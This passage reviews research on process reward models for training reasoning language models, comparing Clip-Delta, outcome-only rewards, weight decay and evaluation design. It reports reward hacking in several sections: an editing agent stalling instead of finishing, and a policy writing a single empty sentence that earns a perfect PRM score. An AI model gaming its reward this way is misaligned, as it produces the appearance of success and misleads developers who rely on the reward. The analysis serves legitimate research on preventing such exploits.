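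These figures account only for chance variation in which problems are in the test set. Accuracy also varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also chose Clip-Delta for the six-model comparison after testing three variants on the first model, apparently on the test set, which would make the first row of the table somewhat too favorable to Clip-Delta.

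The sampling gain is more convincing because it is positive for all six models. If Clip-Delta made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The models are not fully independent tests because they share training questions and a PRM recipe, but a gain of about one point in sampling accuracy is probably real.

Clip-Delta may mainly have made the policy more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes, rather than teaching it to solve more problems. Pass@16, which Gao and colleagues treat as a rough upper limit on what a model can do, hardly moved. A larger success reward could have the same effect without any step scores, because the KL penalty constrains the policy less when rewards are larger. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

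Most of the accuracy gain came from the success reward. Averaged over the six models, it raised greedy accuracy by 1.6 points over the untrained models, and adding Clip-Delta brought the gain to 2.0 points.

### The case for leaving step scores out

The best-known argument against training with PRMs comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on checkable answers. DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It explained that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and that a policy trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, which takes extra work and computing power to contain. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, and cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

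Clip and Delta address only the part of the third reason that concerns length. DeepSeek also trained at a far larger scale than the other experiments in this section, whose policies all had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Outcome-only training has since become a standard method. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable answers a core driver of progress in reasoning models, although its own method adds step scores. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, the video-editing study, cites a 2026 paper by Pu and colleagues, who argue that outcome rewards can suffice even for long tasks if the agent explores widely enough.

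Step scores also cost computing power that a developer could spend on the success reward. Ding and colleagues measured 46.8 seconds per training step without a PRM and 80.8 seconds with one, even though the PRM ran on eight GPUs of its own. Two changes to the outcome-only recipe that Gao and colleagues tested had effects as large as Clip-Delta's:

- For Qwen2-7B, quadrupling the number of questions per batch raised greedy accuracy by 1.08 points, against 0.40 from Clip-Delta.
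- For Qwen2-1.5B, sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 questions instead of one answer to each of 8,192 raised sampling accuracy by 1.23 points, against 1.15 from Clip-Delta. This change kept the batch size the same.

### Later results in favour of step scores

The argument for step scores is that they can provide a signal on questions where the success reward gives none. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's sampled answers were wrong for 45.6% of the MATH training questions. After one epoch of GRPO, the share was still 39.9%.

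The methods that redefine the step reward by progress, by the worst step or by the first mistake all had reported gains over outcome-only training. Two later methods leave the PRM's scores unchanged but limit when those scores count.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives each solution one process score, based on the average of its step scores with a deduction for abrupt changes. Wrong solutions often score well, with an average of 0.56. For each question, the method therefore subtracts the wrong solutions' average score from each wrong solution's score and leaves the scores of right solutions unchanged. A wrong solution that scored 0.736 in a group where wrong solutions averaged 0.643 gets a bonus of only 0.093.

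Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method reached 74.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems with eight sampled solutions per question. Outcome-only training reached 68.4% with eight samples and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, slightly worse than outcome-only training. Giving each step its own reward, with four samples per question, reached 65.7%.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. This would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution. Subtracting it only from wrong solutions widens the gap between right and wrong. If $S$ is the process score, $w$ its weight and $\mu$ the average for wrong solutions, the bonus is

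$$w\,\bigl(S - \mu\,(1-\text{Correct})\bigr) = w\,S + w\mu\,\text{Correct} - w\mu$$

The last term is the same for every solution to a question, so it acts as a baseline. The middle term is an extra success reward. Their experiments support this reading. Subtracting one average from all solutions, which is a true baseline, gave 63.8% accuracy with four samples per question, compared with 74.1% for the full method. This suggests that step scores can help if the success reward clearly outweighs them. Gao and colleagues had already set the success reward at five times the maximum step score.

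The paper averages its results over ten runs but does not make clear whether the policy was trained ten times or trained once and evaluated ten times. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method again did best on MATH, but on AMC23 it scored 57.0%, while an outcome-only baseline scored 66.0%.

Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, and ordinary GRPO otherwise. They report average relative gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion one. Relative gains exaggerate small changes on hard benchmarks. For example, the larger policy's score on the AIME competition problems rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a 50% relative gain that is probably one extra problem out of 30. On 500 MATH problems, the gains over GRPO were 1.8 and 0.7 points. For the smaller policy, an outcome-only variant of GRPO that corrects a bias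 in its formula scored 44.4%, compared with 41.6% for their method.

### Other methods that weight steps as Delta does

Delta weights each step before the last by that step's own score plus a success reward that all steps share. Three of the 2026 experiments use weights of nearly this form, so they test Delta's update indirectly.

Ding and colleagues weight each token by the standardized score of its segment, plus the outcome reward relative to the group's average. Standardizing with a fixed mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.289 avoided the late collapse. They also penalize answers longer than 1,024 tokens. The gap between the best and worst possible step scores is about 1.7 times the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, compared with 0.2 times in Gao and colleagues' setup.

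Agrawal and colleagues normally weight a step by its return-to-go, the sum of its own raw score and all later ones. In a simplified version, they used only the step's own score. In the video-editing study, a language model scores each turn 1, 0 or −1, and the turn's weight is the outcome reward plus 0.5 times its standardized score.

| Experiment | Policy | Outcome reward alone | With each step's own score |
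| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and colleagues, 500 MATH problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Ding and colleagues, 500 MATH problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 500 MATH problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| Video editing, score from 0 to 1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.413 | 0.334 |

Ding and colleagues' gain of 3.2 points amounts to 16 problems, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. They report no repeated runs, and for the smaller model they stopped the GRPO run at the second epoch and their own at the eighth. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, and the minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues gave 64.2%. These two methods and Ding and colleagues' own use the same step scores very differently but finished within two problems of one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about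 which is best.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, accuracy depended heavily on where steps ended. They cut each solution at up to five points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. When they cut it into equal parts instead, accuracy fell to 29.8%, and with random cuts it fell to 2.4%, both below the untrained model's 49.8%. They suspect that such segments mix right and wrong reasoning. For Clip, cutting the text at fixed intervals would stop the policy from merging steps, but this result suggests that it could ruin the scores.

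In the video-editing study, the agent exploited its process reward by not finishing. It hit a budget, such as the limit of 100 turns per task, in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. It used 166 tool calls per attempt instead of 52. When choosing shots for a trailer, it scored 0.482, while the untrained model scored 0.657.

The judge's rules probably explain this. A turn that finds new relevant information can earn 1, while a routine file operation earns 0. An agent that inspects another clip can therefore get a higher weight than one that writes its final answer at the same point. Delta's update should also produce this preference for filler over finishing. The process reward had a larger relative weight here than in Gao and colleagues' runs, and the tasks were much longer, so the effect may be weaker for short mathematical solutions.

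### Reducing the weight to zero

The remedy in the video-editing study, reducing the process weight to zero, doesn't depend on the form of the process reward. The weight started at 0.5 and followed this schedule:

$$0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for update } u \text{ from 20 to 30}$$

The weight dropped quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The last 20 updates used the outcome reward alone. The share of attempts cut off fell to 6.2%, and the average score over all 81 test tasks rose to 0.447, above both other runs. Nearly all the lead over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task.

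Decaying the added reward's weight to zero also restores the original objective, and with it the original optimal policy. Unlike potential-based shaping, this works even for raw step scores, without any condition on the potential of a finished solution.

The guarantee covers the final objective but not the policy that training reaches. After decay, the agent still made 100 tool calls per attempt, almost twice as many as after outcome-only training. The extra inspection may be why it did better on the longest tasks, but a bad habit could persist in the same way. A policy can also collapse before the weight reaches zero, as Gao and colleagues' model did with raw step scores. It then produces few right answers for the success reward to reinforce.

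Decay and bounded rewards could therefore work well together. Clip-Delta would limit the damage early in training, and decay would remove the remaining bias. The developer could also stop running the PRM once its weight is zero. Timing the decay is difficult, though. The researchers chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they trained each setting only once.

### Exploits that no bound prevents

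Bounding the return limits how much a policy can gain from a PRM's mistakes, but it does not correct them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The reward was the last step's score for Skywork's PRM and the lowest step score for Qwen's. Neither reward could exceed 1, however long the solution.

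With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

To test how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed about 43% of the gain. In another test, they gave the PRMs the solutions without the questions. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by only 0.07 on average, so it seems to score the text mostly without regard to the question.

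These problems were very hard for such a small model, so low accuracy alone does not show that training did harm. Agrawal and colleagues provide clearer evidence of harm because they used problems that their policy could often solve. They rewarded the policy with the product of its step scores, which also cannot exceed 1. It solved 14.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. Its solutions averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but only 0.03 under a second PRM. A 7-billion-parameter policy lost less than one point.

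Clip would not penalize the empty sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write, and Delta would reward it if another empty sentence followed. On a question that the policy solves 3% of the time, a success reward of 5 averages only 0.15, while Delta's process reward can reach 1. Step scores are therefore easiest to exploit on hard questions, where developers most want to use them.

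### What a decisive comparison would need

The 2026 papers mainly compare their methods with averages, minimums and products of step scores, not with Clip or Delta themselves. A direct comparison would need five versions of the same training run:

- The success reward alone.
- A larger success reward, to test whether Clip-Delta's sampling gain comes only from a stronger push against the KL penalty.
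- The success reward with a larger batch that uses the computing power saved by not running a PRM.
- Clip-Delta with a fixed weight.
- Clip-Delta with a weight that falls to zero.

The developer would have to choose the threshold on separate problems, publish it and record the number of steps per solution.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. The greedy gains in the six-model comparison have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. If repeated runs vary by a similar amount, reliably detecting a gain of 0.4 points would take about ten runs of each version. Three or four would be enough to detect a gain of 1.2 points in sampling accuracy.

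Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about eight hours on 32 GPUs, or about 256 GPU-hours, so fifty such runs would take about 13,000. If the larger success reward or the larger batch matched Clip-Delta, a developer would have no reason to train a PRM for this purpose.
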